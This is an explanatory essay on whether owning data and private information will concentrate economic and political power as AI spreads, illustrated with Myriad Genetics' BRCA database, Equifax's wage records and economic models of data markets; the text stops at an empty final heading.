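# Information as a strategic asset: whether control of data will concentrate power in an AI economy

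## The claim that information will confer power, and what it would take to be true

Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect that as AI spreads, the people and organisations that control data and private knowledge will gain power over markets, workers and governments. They reason that if anyone can rent a system that can analyse, write and plan, analysis becomes cheap, while scarce information that competitors cannot feed into the same system, such as customer records, measurements and unpublished know-how, stays valuable. Other writers think that information will matter less than the machines that process it, or the money that buys the machines. Most of this dispute predates AI. Economists have written about information as an asset since at least the 1940s, and some firms have long made their money from records that nobody else had.

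Scientists at Myriad Genetics, a testing company in Salt Lake City, co-discovered BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes in which some variants raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and the company held patents on them. Cook-Deegan, Geary and colleagues (2024) recount in *Sorry you asked?* how Myriad used warning letters and two lawsuits that ended in settlements to drive its commercial rivals out of the American market by 1998. Almost every American sample then came to Myriad, which built a record of variants and their links to cancer that no one else could match. In 2004 it stopped sharing most of that record with public databases.

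The record let Myriad classify rare variants that a laboratory with the same machines could not. Reading the letters of a gene is routine, but a laboratory can classify a rare variant only by finding other people who carry it and learning whether they fell ill. Otherwise it reports a "variant of unknown significance", which doesn't help the patient or the doctor. Myriad claimed that only 3% of its tests ended that way, against about 20% at most European laboratories, according to Levy (2013), in *Our Shared Code*. Outsiders could not check Myriad's comparison, because the secrecy that made the record valuable also kept the company's classifications out of peer review, and doctors had to take them on faith.

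Between 1998 and 2013 Myriad's price for full BRCA testing rose from $2,400 to around $4,100, even as the cost of sequencing DNA collapsed. Myriad held patents as well as its database throughout those years, so the price rise can't be credited to the database alone. On 13 June 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that nobody can patent naturally occurring DNA, and by noon two competitors were offering BRCA tests, but Myriad still had its database. *Myriad After Myriad*, a law article written after the ruling, describes a company that planned to rely less on patents and more on its records as it expanded in Europe, and predicts that anyone who wanted the data opened would find it difficult.

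Competing laboratories had a strong reason to catch up with Myriad, and most of them pooled their data. BRCA Exchange, a free public database, made its first release in October 2016 with 11,923 variants, fewer than Myriad held. By March 2024 it had 72,467. Cook-Deegan and colleagues expect Myriad's advantage to dissipate as the public record grows. Myriad now contributes to ClinVar, the US government's open archive of genetic variants, but it has submitted little on BRCA1 and BRCA2, where its lead was greatest. In spring 2024 ClinVar's *Myriad Genetics, Inc* page showed 15,099 submissions, of which 119 concerned BRCA1 and 185 BRCA2, compared with 1,549 for APC, a gene linked to colon cancer.

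### Data, information and knowledge

Data are recorded observations, information is whatever reduces uncertainty about a decision, and knowledge is the ability to act on information. A baker's till roll is data. The fact that rainy Mondays bring half the usual customers is information to the baker deciding on Sunday night how much dough to make, but not to the dentist next door, whose decisions it doesn't affect. Baking a small batch well takes knowledge, much of which the baker has never written down. Economists call this unwritten part tacit knowledge.

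In Myriad's case, the data were gene sequences and the accompanying medical histories, the information was whether a given variant was associated with cancer, and the knowledge was held by the specialists who could turn a result into advice. These differ greatly in cost. *Big Data Sharing*, a study of BRCA databases, includes an estimate by some professionals that interpreting a complete genome costs ten times as much as sequencing it. Arguments about AI often blur these distinctions, using "data" to mean either logs that nobody has read or an expert's settled judgement, and evidence about the logs may not apply to the judgement.

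### Why information is an odd thing to own

Information is nonrival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. A thousand bakers can follow the same recipe at once. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have built a model of the data economy on this property. Information is also excludable, meaning that its owner can withhold it, but only with effort. A baker can lock up a recipe or bind the staff by contract, and an assistant may still leave and open a competing shop. Information is also expensive to produce and cheap to copy. Surveying a valley, for example, costs far more than photographing the finished map.

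*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) explains why information is hard to sell. Because information costs very little to pass on, society does best when everyone gets it free, but then private firms have no reason to look for it. If an owner charges for it, the first buyer can copy it and undersell the owner. Buyers also struggle to judge its value, a problem known as Arrow's information paradox. Suppose a stranger offers, for a fee, to name a house that will soon be for sale at half its value. The buyer cannot tell what the tip is worth without hearing the address, and after hearing it has no need to pay. Arrow thought buyers may instead pay what that class of information has been worth on average in the past, so they buy the wrong amount and the information often reaches the wrong people.

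Legal rights ease the problem because a seller who can enforce them can show buyers the information before selling it. Arrow doubted that any law could give an owner full control over something so intangible, since using information productively reveals at least part of it and employees carry it from firm to firm. An owner without legal protection can keep the information secret and profit by using it, but this wastes it from society's point of view and may also be poor business, since the owner is not always best able to exploit it.

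Myriad took roughly that course. It sold answers, one patient at a time, and kept the database. Even the answers leaked: a group of medical professionals set out to rebuild the database by asking patients to submit their Myriad results to a public one, as Levy reports. (Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, claimed in 2026 that AI turns Arrow's paradox round, because a buyer of AI must reveal its own knowledge to make the purchase useful.)

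The paradox hardly affects some information. The credit bureau Equifax runs the Work Number, a database of wages and jobs that covers at least 99 million American workers. The company fills it through exclusive contracts with employers and payroll firms, according to Common Dreams' *Senators Demand Answers on Equifax Plan to 'Profiteer'*. A lender knows what kind of information a record contains before buying it and lacks only the figure. In April Equifax (2026) announced a product that tells lenders, at the start of a loan application, whether the Work Number has a record for the applicant, so they can check that a record exists without seeing its contents. Wage records also go out of date, so a copy made in spring is worth little by autumn. And because a record is nonrival, Equifax can sell it repeatedly. *Can We Still Govern?'s The Means-Testing Industrial Complex*, a critic's account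 of the business, describes how three agencies may each buy the same income record, often at different prices, when a laid-off worker applies for health cover, food aid and help with heating.

### Power over prices, over decisions and over government

"Power" in these arguments can mean several things. The most familiar is market power, the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing most customers. Equifax raised its price to North Carolina's Medicaid programme, the state's public health insurance for people on low incomes, by 24% in 2022 and by 36% in 2024. "We have very little leverage and recourse to back out," the programme's director told the *New York Times*.

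Private lenders make the same complaint in a class action against Equifax. They allege that it signs payroll companies to multiyear exclusive deals, pays them a share of revenue and has spent billions of dollars buying potential competitors, according to HousingWire's *Lenders file class action lawsuit against Equifax*. In February 2025 a federal judge let the case proceed, holding that the lenders had plausibly alleged a "moat" around important data and prices above the competitive level, according to MLex's *Equifax denied motion to dismiss Greystone US monopolization claims* (2025). The judge decided only that the allegations, if true, would amount to a case, and Equifax has defended its platform. National Mortgage News' *Court says Equifax VOIE terms must be rewritten* reports that the judge later ordered the company to revise its customer agreements, in a dispute over an arbitration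 clause it had added during the suit.

Power inside an organisation, by contrast, consists of decision rights, the authority over how to use an asset, and it can move without any price changing. A shopkeeper who alone knows what the neighbourhood buys has a strong claim to choose the stock. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could gather such local knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) reply in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI can now record and transfer much of it. They point to Walmart, where analysts at headquarters work from detailed checkout data and may know more about demand in a distant shop than the staff there. If head office then takes over the ordering, the local manager loses most of the job's discretion. The firm may still sell the same goods at the same prices, in which case the change would not show up in a study of market shares.

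Information can give power over government to an outsider or to officials themselves. North Carolina, for example, depends on a private holder of records. Officials who hold records on everyone can use them against opponents. If this goes far enough, a small group makes the decisions that many people used to share, which writers on AI call power concentration. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that centralised economic power can lead to centralised political power. Equifax had less power than this. It could set the price of a wage record, but Congress decided who must prove their income and how often. In 2025 Congress increased the number of checks, which Equifax's chief executive described to investors as a "massive" opportunity.

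### Four claims in a chain

The forecast that information will confer power in an AI economy consists of four claims:

- Claim A: more data, or data that nobody else has, give better products or better decisions.
- Claim B: the advantage lasts.
- Claim C: advancing AI enlarges the advantage.
- Claim D: the advantage becomes power over firms, workers or the state.

The argument weakens if any one of the four claims fails. Someone who gave each claim an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were true, should give all four together only about a 41% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

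Claim A fails if a product stops improving long before its maker runs out of new records to add. Claim B fails if rivals can collect, buy or pool equivalent data, as the BRCA laboratories largely did. Myriad had many profitable years first, however, and a ten-year advantage may be enough to matter. Claim D fails if customers can go elsewhere, or if a court or regulator intervenes.

Claim C is the one specific to AI, which could make private records more or less valuable. A private record becomes more valuable if AI can extract more from it, and less valuable if AI can reach the same answer from public material. Genetics went through a comparable change when the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $12 million to about $1,200 in the decade to 2015. Once patents were no longer an obstacle, better machines helped other laboratories test many genes at once and find variants themselves,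 rather than entrenching the firm with the largest archive. By 2022, 43 companies offered panels for hereditary breast and gynaecological cancers.

Equifax fits the chain awkwardly. Claim A hardly needs testing there, because the record is the product. The lenders' suit dates Equifax's control of the Work Number to an acquisition in 2007, so claim B has held for a long time, and state budgets show the effects described in claim D. But none of this depends on AI. The case supports the older idea that exclusive records can confer power, at least where contracts lock up the supply and the law obliges the buyer to check. It neither supports nor weakens claim C.

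### Rival candidates for the decisive asset

Even if all four claims are true, some other asset could matter more. The usual candidate is computing power, the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that the computation behind leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Others would name the capital that pays for it, or the people who know how to build the systems and who, as Arrow noticed of employees in general, take their knowledge with them when they leave. The newest candidate is AI labour, meaning systems that do the cognitive work people now do. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, has pictured this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Whoever controlled such a workforce might not need to own much information, because the systems could find it themselves.

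Computing power has one advantage over information as a basis for power. A chip that is busy on one firm's job cannot do another's, so its owner excludes everyone else by using it, without secrecy or contracts. But a competitor with enough money can order more chips, while no amount of money would have given a rival laboratory access to the patients Myriad tested while it had the market to itself. So the useful test for each asset is whether a competitor with plenty of the others would still be held back without it. A well-funded laboratory that wanted to match Myriad's BRCA test in 2014 lacked patient records, while a start-up that wants to train a leading AI model today may run short of chips long before it runs short of text.

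### What each kind of evidence can show

An economic model shows what follows from its assumptions, so a finding that the market leader stays ahead may simply reflect an assumption that old data never lose their value. An experiment can isolate the effect of extra data, but only in one product at one time. Observational studies can cover many more products and longer periods, but they show patterns without establishing causes. In the BRCA testing market, for example, the patents were struck down, sequencing became cheap, insurers changed how they paid for tests and public databases opened, all within a few years. Cook-Deegan and colleagues criticise several studies that attributed a drop in investment to the loss of the patents alone.

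Court records contain internal documents that researchers would otherwise never see, though a complaint is one party's account and a judgment concerns one company in one market. Scenarios of the future can show a possible route from an informational lead to political power and where somebody could intervene, but not how likely anyone is to take that route.

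## Economic models of data and market power

Economists have studied claims A and B, that more data help a firm and that the advantage lasts, mostly with models. They make assumptions about how data are generated, who may use them and what they improve, then work out how rational firms and customers would behave. Their results range from a market that stays open to competition to one that a single firm takes over permanently. Most of the differences come from assumptions about who else can use a firm's data and how soon additional records stop helping.

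### Who gets to use a nonrival record

Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, use self-driving cars as their running example. Each mile in a Tesla leaves a record that Tesla can learn from, and because the record is nonrival, Waymo and Uber could learn from it at the same time. The model economy contains many firms, each making its own variety of product, and every unit that customers consume creates one unit of data. A firm's output depends on its workers and its data:

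output = data^η × workers

The exponent η (eta) measures how much data matter. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.06, mainly by guessing that data account for about 5% of national income. At that value, doubling the data lets the same workers produce about 4% more. Image-recognition experiments gave some support for the shape of this relationship, but not for the value of 0.06.

Sharing data has two drawbacks. People dislike losing their privacy, and in the benchmark case, sharing all of a person's data with every firm is as bad for them as losing 10% of their consumption. Firms also fear creative destruction, or being replaced by newcomers. The more competitors know about a firm's customers, the likelier they are to displace it. A firm that sold all its data could expect to survive only about five years.

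Jones and Tonetti then compare different owners of the data with an imaginary planner who weighs all of this on society's behalf and lets other firms use 56% of each firm's data. When firms own the data, they use all of their own, because they have no reason to count the customer's loss of privacy, but they sell only 13% of it to others. This leaves people as badly off as if they consumed 7.5% less than under the planner. Selling so little data gives people some unintended privacy, worth about 3% of consumption, but they lose more than that because products are worse than they could have been.

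Hoarding data also protects incumbents. When firms own the data, a newcomer replaces a given firm about once in 300 years, compared with about once in 20 years when consumers own it. This is the closest the model comes to supporting claim B. However, Jones and Tonetti assume that disclosing data makes replacement more likely. They also chose the strength of this effect, then varied it widely to see how the results changed.

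If consumers own the data, they sell 49%, and welfare is within half a percent of what a social planner would achieve. They sell slightly too little because firms with some pricing power pay less for data than the data are worth to society. Firm ownership produces higher welfare only when firms face little risk of being replaced and people care a great deal about privacy, and then by less than 1%. The journal version, Jones and Tonetti (2020), still supports consumer ownership.

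That result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that selling data is nearly free, because the intermediaries who buy it from consumers and resell it compete away their own profits. A shopper who had to negotiate with a hundred firms over a few pence each would probably not bother, and the data would go unused. The second is that consumers cannot promise to sell to only one firm. If they could, each firm would pay its customers for exclusivity and the hoarding would return, whoever owned the data at the start. The model therefore rules out contracts like Equifax's exclusive deals with payroll companies.

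If a government banned the sale of data, perhaps to protect privacy, welfare would be far lower than under either form of ownership, at about 40% of what a social planner would achieve. Doubling a firm's data adds only 4% to its output, but the loss is large because the benchmark economy has close to 100,000 firms. When consumers own and sell their data, each firm learns from the customers of all the others and has roughly 47,000 times as much useful data per unit sold as it would under the ban. Because the model raises data to a small power, this makes consumption per person only about twice as high as under the ban. With ten firms, the same formula gives a difference of about 11%.

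The economic cost of a ban depends heavily on how many firms could use one another's records. Jones and Tonetti treat every firm's data as equally useful to every other firm. A hospital's scans would be of little use to a bakery, however, and Jones and Tonetti say that their model fits a single industry, such as radiology, better than a whole economy.

Neither form of ownership produces a dominant firm in this model, because each firm is tiny and has a fixed degree of pricing power over its own variety. Jones and Tonetti point out that the firms would like to merge into one. A merged firm could use everybody's data without strengthening a competitor, so the firms have a strong motive to concentrate, but the model's structure prevents them from doing so.

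Property rights alone do not determine whether an economy uses its data well, because the result also depends on what the data are used for. *Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy* (Cong, Xie and Zhang, 2021) models data as an input to research instead of production. Consumers own their data in this model too, yet firms use too much of them, because monopoly pricing draws workers out of research and firms replace them with data. The paper recommends subsidising research wages over restricting data. *Endogenous Growth Under Multiple Uses of Data* (Cong, Wei and colleagues, 2021), which models data as an input to both production and research, finds that firms use too little data, because nobody pays consumers for the help that their data give to firms that don't exist yet.

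### Data as better forecasts

*A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) treats data as a tool firms use for prediction. In each period, a firm has a best way to run its business, such as the right amount of dough for a baker to prepare. Part of that best choice drifts slowly and part is pure chance. The further the firm's choice falls from the best one, the worse its product. Each sale gives the firm a noisy hint about the drifting part, and the firm combines these hints using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence.

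The arithmetic is simple if one works with precision, which is one divided by the variance of the forecast (the average squared error). Precisions add up. Suppose that before seeing any data the firm's forecast has a variance of 1, and so a precision of 1, and that each observation adds a precision of 0.01. After n observations:

forecast variance = 1 / (1 + 0.01n)

| Observations | Precision | Forecast variance | Precision lost in one period if the target drifts |
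|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.50 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 11 | 0.091 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 101 | 0.0099 | 50% |

Going from 100 observations to 1,000 cuts the variance by 0.41, but adding another 9,000 cuts it by only 0.08. Returns diminish because error cannot fall below zero, so a firm that already predicts well has little left to gain. Some of the future is also pure chance, and a baker cannot predict tomorrow's burst water main from any number of sales records. Farboodi and Veldkamp show that, under these limits, accumulating data cannot by itself keep an economy growing.

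The exception is research. If data help a firm find lasting improvements that build on one another, growth can continue, and they argue that statisticians should count data used in research separately. Their estimates for the United States suggest that firms have already captured much of the potential gain from ordinary prediction. Unlimited data would have raised national output by almost 30% in 2003 but by only 12% in 2018. These figures are based on the errors in public companies' own sales forecasts, which fell over the period. The model uses these errors to measure how much firms know.

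#### Small gains in large markets

A small improvement in forecasts can be worth a lot to a firm that uses them often. If a firm loses $1 per sale for each unit of forecast variance, going from 1,000 to 10,000 observations saves it about 8 cents a sale. With 10,000 sales a year, it saves $810, which might not cover the cost of collecting the extra 9,000 records. With a billion sales, the same records save it $81 million. So a large firm will keep paying for data long after a small competitor has sensibly stopped, even if the same amount of data gives both firms equally accurate forecasts.

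Competition can magnify the gap further. Suppose two firms have equal costs, all customers want the better forecast, and one firm has 1,000 observations while the other has 10,000. At equal prices, the leader takes every customer because its forecast is worth 8 cents more. But if it charges more than 8 cents above cost, the laggard can undercut it. If both firms had ten times as much data, the leader would still take the whole market, but its edge would shrink to less than one cent. Diminishing returns can thus remove most of a leader's market power without reducing its market share, a change that share data alone would not show.

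In a contest with a fixed prize, such as two traders racing to act on the same news or two laboratories racing to file the same patent, rivals cannot compete by cutting prices, so the slightly better forecaster keeps the full value of winning. Farboodi and Veldkamp describe a related case in which firms use data for marketing that draws customers away from one another. Each firm gains from its own data, but in the extreme version other firms' losses exactly cancel those gains, and society gains nothing. A firm can therefore still profit from having more data than its competitors long after extra data have stopped improving anything.

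#### The data feedback loop

In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, firms get data from their sales. A firm that predicts well makes better goods and earns more on each, so it produces more and collects more data from the extra transactions. This data feedback loop is strongest when a firm knows little, because each observation then improves the product most. Diminishing returns dominate later. As a result, a new firm's knowledge follows an S-shaped path, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then leveling off.

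A slow start can trap a firm, because a firm with little data makes poor goods, sells few of them and so collects little data. If established firms already have a lot of data, good products are plentiful and cheap, which makes the newcomer's early years even harder. It may have to sell at a loss for a while as an investment in data. Farboodi and Veldkamp liken this to the early years of Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion before it became very profitable. They conclude that firms will tend to be either small with little data or large with a lot of it, and that few will be in between.

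New firms can escape the trap by buying data, which speeds their growth. Where there is a great deal to learn, the trap does not arise, because diminishing returns set in from the first record and growth is no longer S-shaped. Farboodi and Veldkamp assume that no firm is big enough to influence prices, so their model can explain why some firms grow large but cannot show whether a large firm would use its data to become a monopolist.

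#### Why stale data help the larger firm

The last column of the table shows what happens if the best choice drifts at random, with a variance of 0.01 in each period. Old observations then become less informative about the current best choice. A firm with 100 observations loses only 2% of its precision, because its estimate was already imprecise, while a firm with 10,000 loses half. Farboodi and Veldkamp derive the general result that the more a firm knows, the larger the share of its knowledge that goes out of date. By their estimates, accountants who write off data at a constant rate of 6.6% a year would undervalue it by about half.

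Ageing data protects newcomers from a competitor that has stopped collecting, but not from one that has more customers today. Suppose one firm gathers 1,000 fresh observations per period and another gathers 10,000. If the target stands still, both variances approach zero, and the gap between them is below 0.009 after ten periods and below 0.001 after a hundred. If the target drifts as in the table, the smaller firm's variance settles at about 0.027 and the larger firm's at about 0.006, leaving a permanent gap of about 0.021. Fast ageing reduces the value of an archive and increases the value of a large current flow of users. Claim B is therefore weakest for a leader whose strength is an old, fixed stock of records about something changeable.

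### When a lead tips the market

*Competing with Big Data* (Prüfer and Schottmüller, 2021) models a market with two firms that watch each other and repeatedly decide how much to spend on improving quality. Serving users produces data about what they want, so the firm with more users can improve its quality at lower cost.

In a hypothetical example, two search engines can each make a given improvement for $100 million divided by their share of users. The one with 80% of users pays $125 million and the one with 20% pays $500 million. If the improvement would bring in $300 million, the smaller firm won't make it. Even if the smaller firm found a cheaper improvement, it would expect the larger one to match it at a quarter of the cost. The smaller firm therefore stops trying and loses more users, which raises its costs again. Prüfer and Schottmüller find that under mild conditions the market tips,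 meaning that it moves to one dominant firm. The winner then has little reason to improve because no rival is close behind, so users see little improvement from either firm.

They add that tipping can spread between markets. User data from one market may reduce the cost of improvement in a connected one. For example, location data from a map service might make a restaurant guide cheaper to improve. A dominant firm can then enter the second market with an advantage and repeat the process. Their remedy is to make competitors share their user data, which equalises the cost of improvement and lets the smaller firm keep competing. Tipping depends on extra users continuing to lower that cost. If the smaller firm already has enough data to be on the flat part of Farboodi and Veldkamp's curve, having 20% of the users may be almost as useful to it as having 80%, and the market can stay contested with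 very unequal shares.

#### How a follower can overtake

*Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models two firms that compete for customers mainly on price. Each firm's product improves as it serves more customers, until it has nothing more to learn. Because serving customers now improves the product later, a firm may price below cost to win them. Whether the leader keeps its position depends on the shape of each firm's learning curve and on how much data each firm starts with.

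Suppose a leader's product is worth $10 more to each customer than it costs to make and cannot be improved further. An entrant's product is worth only $8 above cost today but would be worth $11 above cost after a year of serving the market. If the entrant wins the first year, it can earn $1 per customer in every later year. At a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that a dollar next year counts as 90 cents now, those future earnings are worth $9 per customer today, much more than the entrant's initial $2 disadvantage. To keep the entrant out, the leader would have to sell at about $7 below cost every year, so it would do better to leave the market.

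The result reverses if the leader is still learning as fast as the entrant, because the $2 gap then persists. It also reverses if the entrant cannot raise the money for its first year. So a data lead is most vulnerable when the leader has little left to learn, the entrant could eventually offer a better product, and someone will fund the entrant's losses. Without that funding, the entrant's need for capital protects the leader more than the data do.

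The argument above for compulsory sharing leaves out its effect on prices. Firms price low partly to win data that their competitors will lack, so a firm that must share whatever it learns has less reason to offer low prices. Sharing can narrow the gap between leader and follower but also soften competition for new customers, and which effect is larger depends on how far ahead the leader is.

#### Learning across users and learning about one user

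Hagiu and Wright also distinguish two kinds of learning from customer data. In across-user learning, one customer's data improve the product for everyone. For example, a map service that detects a traffic jam from some drivers' phones can warn other drivers. In within-user learning, a customer's data improve the product only for that customer, as when a thermostat learns one household's schedule.

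The difference matters most for new customers. The map service with the most drivers is better even for someone who has never used it, so its advantage extends to the whole market. New drivers may also choose a service partly because they expect others to choose it, and they can then be stuck on an inferior product that none of them would leave unless the others did too. The thermostat maker has no data on a new customer's household, so it competes for that customer on equal terms with new entrants. Its advantage is with existing customers, who would have to train a new device from scratch if they switched.

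The two kinds of learning call for different remedies. A rule that lets people take their own records to a competitor would remove much of the within-user advantage. It would do little about across-user learning, because one driver's history is nearly useless without everybody else's. In that case a competitor needs pooled data, like the shared BRCA database. Many products learn in both ways, which gives the leader an advantage with new customers and a further hold on existing ones.

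### What one person's data reveal about another

In the models so far, each person's data concern only that person, and the price of data reflects how much the person minds giving them up. But people resemble their neighbours, relatives and friends, so one person's records help a firm make predictions about the others. Economists call a sale's effect on people who took no part in it an externality. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows that these data externalities lower the price of data and increase the amount shared.

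A simple version of their argument has two people, Ann and Ben, and one platform that would gain $1 from knowing everything relevant about either of them. Ann values her privacy at 50 cents and Ben values his at $2. If Ann's and Ben's data were unrelated, Ann should sell hers and Ben should keep his, because the platform would pay at most $1 for either. But if their habits have a correlation of 0.9, Ann's data reveal 81% (0.9 squared) of what the platform wants to know about Ben.

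Once Ben expects Ann to sell, he has only the remaining 19% to protect, because her sale gives away the rest. He will accept 38 cents, which is 19% of $2. Ann reasons the same way about Ben and accepts 9.5 cents. The platform pays a total of 47.5 cents for information worth $2, while Ann and Ben lose privacy that they value at $2.50. Society is 50 cents worse off, although both agreed to the sale and neither made a mistake.

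This weakens the case for consumer ownership. Jones and Tonetti's consumers sell close to the right amount of data because the price compensates them for the privacy they lose. Ann and Ben also own their data, but the price they accept bears little relation to their loss. Acemoglu and colleagues identify conditions under which closing the data market would leave people better off, whereas a ban more than halves welfare in Jones and Tonetti's benchmark. The results differ because Jones and Tonetti model thousands of firms that make better products from shared data, with a privacy loss that falls only on the seller, while Acemoglu and colleagues concentrate on what one person's data reveals about others. A regulator would have to judge whether the gains from sharing or the harm from such disclosure is larger in the market at hand, and the answer may well differ between tumour scans and browsing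 histories.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms doesn't correct the price of people's data and may make the problem worse. They propose that a mediator process the data before the platform receives it, so that one person's sale reveals less about others.

Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2022), in *The Economics of Social Data*, model an intermediary that buys data from consumers and sells them to a firm that sets prices. When there are many consumers, any one person's record adds almost nothing to what the intermediary can infer from everyone else's. It therefore needs to pay each person very little, and as the number of consumers grows it captures the whole value of the information. The seller can use anonymous data to estimate overall demand, or named data to charge each person a different price. The intermediary removes names only when doing so raises the total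 gains from trade. Since removing them doesn't hurt its profits in that case, an intermediary that anonymises its records may still pay people almost nothing for them.

Data externalities can strengthen or weaken a market leader. A platform with millions of users can fill the gaps in its records cheaply, because its existing data already reveals most of what holdouts could withhold. But similarities between people also help competitors. If Ann's records reveal 81% of the information in Ben's, an entrant that signs up Ann needs Ben much less, and it may learn most of what the leader knows about the population from a modest sample. It would still lack the 19% that is particular to Ben, which matters most for products that depend on within-user learning.

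### Conditions under which data entrench a leader

The table lists the conditions that determine whether control of data concentrates market power in these models. A real market can meet some conditions that favor concentration and others that work against it, for example when data go out of date quickly but only one firm has access to them.

| What varies | Data entrench the leader when | The lead erodes when | Main source |
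|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to extra data | The follower is still on the steep part of the curve | Both firms have enough data to predict almost equally well | Farboodi and Veldkamp |
| Ageing of data | Old records stay useful and nobody else can collect them, or the target drifts and the leader has more current users | The leader relies on an old archive about something that changes | Farboodi and Veldkamp |
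| Access for others | Firms own the data and hoard them, or sign exclusive contracts | Consumers can sell the same data cheaply to several firms | Jones and Tonetti |
| Cost of improvement | More users keep making the next improvement cheaper | Firms share user data, or extra users stop lowering the cost | Prüfer and Schottmüller |
| Room left to learn | The leader is learning as fast as the follower | The leader has nothing more to learn, and the follower has a better product in prospect and money to cover early losses | Hagiu and Wright |
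| Whom the data help | One customer's data improve the product for all, including new customers | Data help only the customer they came from, who can take them elsewhere | Hagiu and Wright |
| Resemblance between people | The leader already covers most people and can buy the remaining data very cheaply | A small sample lets an entrant predict the rest | Acemoglu and colleagues; Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan |

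## Economic models of private information when analysis becomes cheap

Most economic models of data assume that a firm already knows how to analyse what it collects. Claim C, that advancing AI enlarges an informational advantage, depends on what happens when anyone can rent that ability. In *Information-bound society*, Dantuluri argues for the value of private information in three sentences, predicting that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, will produce so much information that "public knowledge becomes worthless and private information priceless".

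Calling public information "worthless" overstates the point. A baker can still use a public weather forecast to decide how much dough to make, but it gives no baker an edge over the others, so competition passes the benefit on to customers. Dantuluri gives no reasons for the prediction, but the economics of complements provides some.

### Records and analysis as complements

Goods are complements when people use them together. If flights to a small island become cheap, more people want hotel rooms there, and because hotels take time to build, the price of a room rises. The price of private records may rise in the same way when analysis becomes cheap.

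Suppose a shop chain can earn an extra $1,000 by choosing the right street for a kiosk. Choosing it takes a private record of local spending and an analyst who charges $900, so the chain will pay at most $100 for the record. If AI cuts the cost of analysis to $10, the chain will pay up to $990. Chains that would earn only $500 extra, and so never bothered before, also become customers. In general:

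highest price of the record = value of the decision − cost of analysis − cost of everything else the decision needs

This is a maximum, and the owner may get much less. If someone else sells an equivalent record, the two owners undercut each other and the chain keeps most of the $990. If an AI system working from property prices and street photographs can pick streets that bring in $950 extra, the private record adds only $50. Another input may also be scarcer than the record. For example, if one landlord owns all the kiosks, the landlord can raise the rent until it absorbs most of the gain.

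The theory of complements predicts that scarce inputs will gain value, but not which inputs will be scarce. The economist Herbert Simon observed that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so abundant information makes attention scarce. *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI* (2026), an essay on what AI will make scarce, lists expertise, collaboration and reliable signals of quality, but not private information.

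### A share that one trader understands

In share trading, information can be turned directly into money. Suppose a share trades at 100 and is equally likely to be worth 90 or 110. One trader learns the true value. If it is 110, the trader buys 1,000 shares and gains 10 on each. If it is 90, the trader borrows 1,000 shares, sells them at 100 and buys them back at 90. Either way the trader gains 10,000, provided the order is too small to move the price.

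Now suppose the company publishes the figures that reveal the value, and thousands of traders have an AI read them in the same second. If the news is good, they all want to buy at 100 and nobody will sell at 100, so the price jumps to 110 before most orders go through. Almost none of these traders profit, even though they know what the sole trader knew.

Better analysis earns a trader money only while others lack it. Suppose everyone's AI reads the figures correctly 80% of the time. After a favourable reading, the price settles at 106, which is 80% of 110 plus 20% of 90. A trader with the only AI that reads the figures perfectly still gains 4 a share when the others' reading is right and 16 when it is wrong, an average of 6.4, or 6,400 on 1,000 shares. That gain disappears once the AI's maker sells it to everybody. The profit comes from exclusive access to either the data or a way of reading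 them. Dantuluri's forecast therefore holds only if the best AI is as widely available as the documents it reads, because a firm that kept a superior model to itself could go on profiting from public knowledge.

### What the trader's gain costs other people

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, compared what advance knowledge is worth to one person with what it is worth to everyone. In his example, each person has 100 units of corn today and will receive 200 next year if the year is good, which is 60% likely, or 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims, each a promise to deliver one unit of corn next year only if the year is good, or only if it is bad. A good-year claim costs 0.3 units of today's corn. A bad-year claim costs 0.5, because corn would be scarcer in a bad year.

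Someone who secretly learns that the year will be good can sell 80 bad-year claims, which will pay nothing, for 40 units and use the proceeds to buy 133 more good-year claims. The table gives the results, with Hirshleifer's measure of expected well-being in the last column.

| Who knows what next year will bring | Corn today | Corn next year if good | Corn next year if bad | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
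| Nobody | 100 | 200 | 80 | 9.54 |
| Everybody | 100 | 200 | 80 | 9.54 |
| One person, who trades only for personal consumption | 100 | 333 | 200 | 10.21 |
| One person, who speculates before the news spreads | 167 if good, 250 if bad | 333 | 200 | 10.88 |

The rise from 9.54 to 10.21 is as good for the informed person as 96% more corn next year in either case. When everybody knows, prices adjust at once and people keep what they already had, so the community would have no reason to pay for the news. All of the informed person's gain comes from the people they trade with.

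Public news does help if people can act on it. For instance, if they can invest corn today in a project that yields a return only in a good year, the news lets everyone choose the right project. Private news may not lead even its holder to do so. Before prices reflect the news, the holder can profit by investing in the wrong project and selling claims on it that will prove worthless. Arrow had worried that private firms would look for too little information. Hirshleifer showed that they may also look for too much, because the private reward can far exceed the social benefit.

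Hirshleifer applied a similar analysis to discovery, which means learning facts that stay hidden until somebody looks for them, such as the properties of an alloy. Advance knowledge of the weather is different because everyone will eventually learn the weather, so the only value is in knowing it first.

His speculator also has a reason to reveal what he knows. Someone who learns that the year will be good puts all 200 units of wealth into good-year claims at 0.3. The claims rise to 0.5 only when other people find out, so after buying, the speculator wants to spread the news. For information whose value lies in predicting a price, this counts against claim B, that the advantage lasts. By contrast, Myriad and Equifax could earn from the same records for years because each customer needed one person's record, and no market price revealed it.

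#### Why an informed person may stay poor

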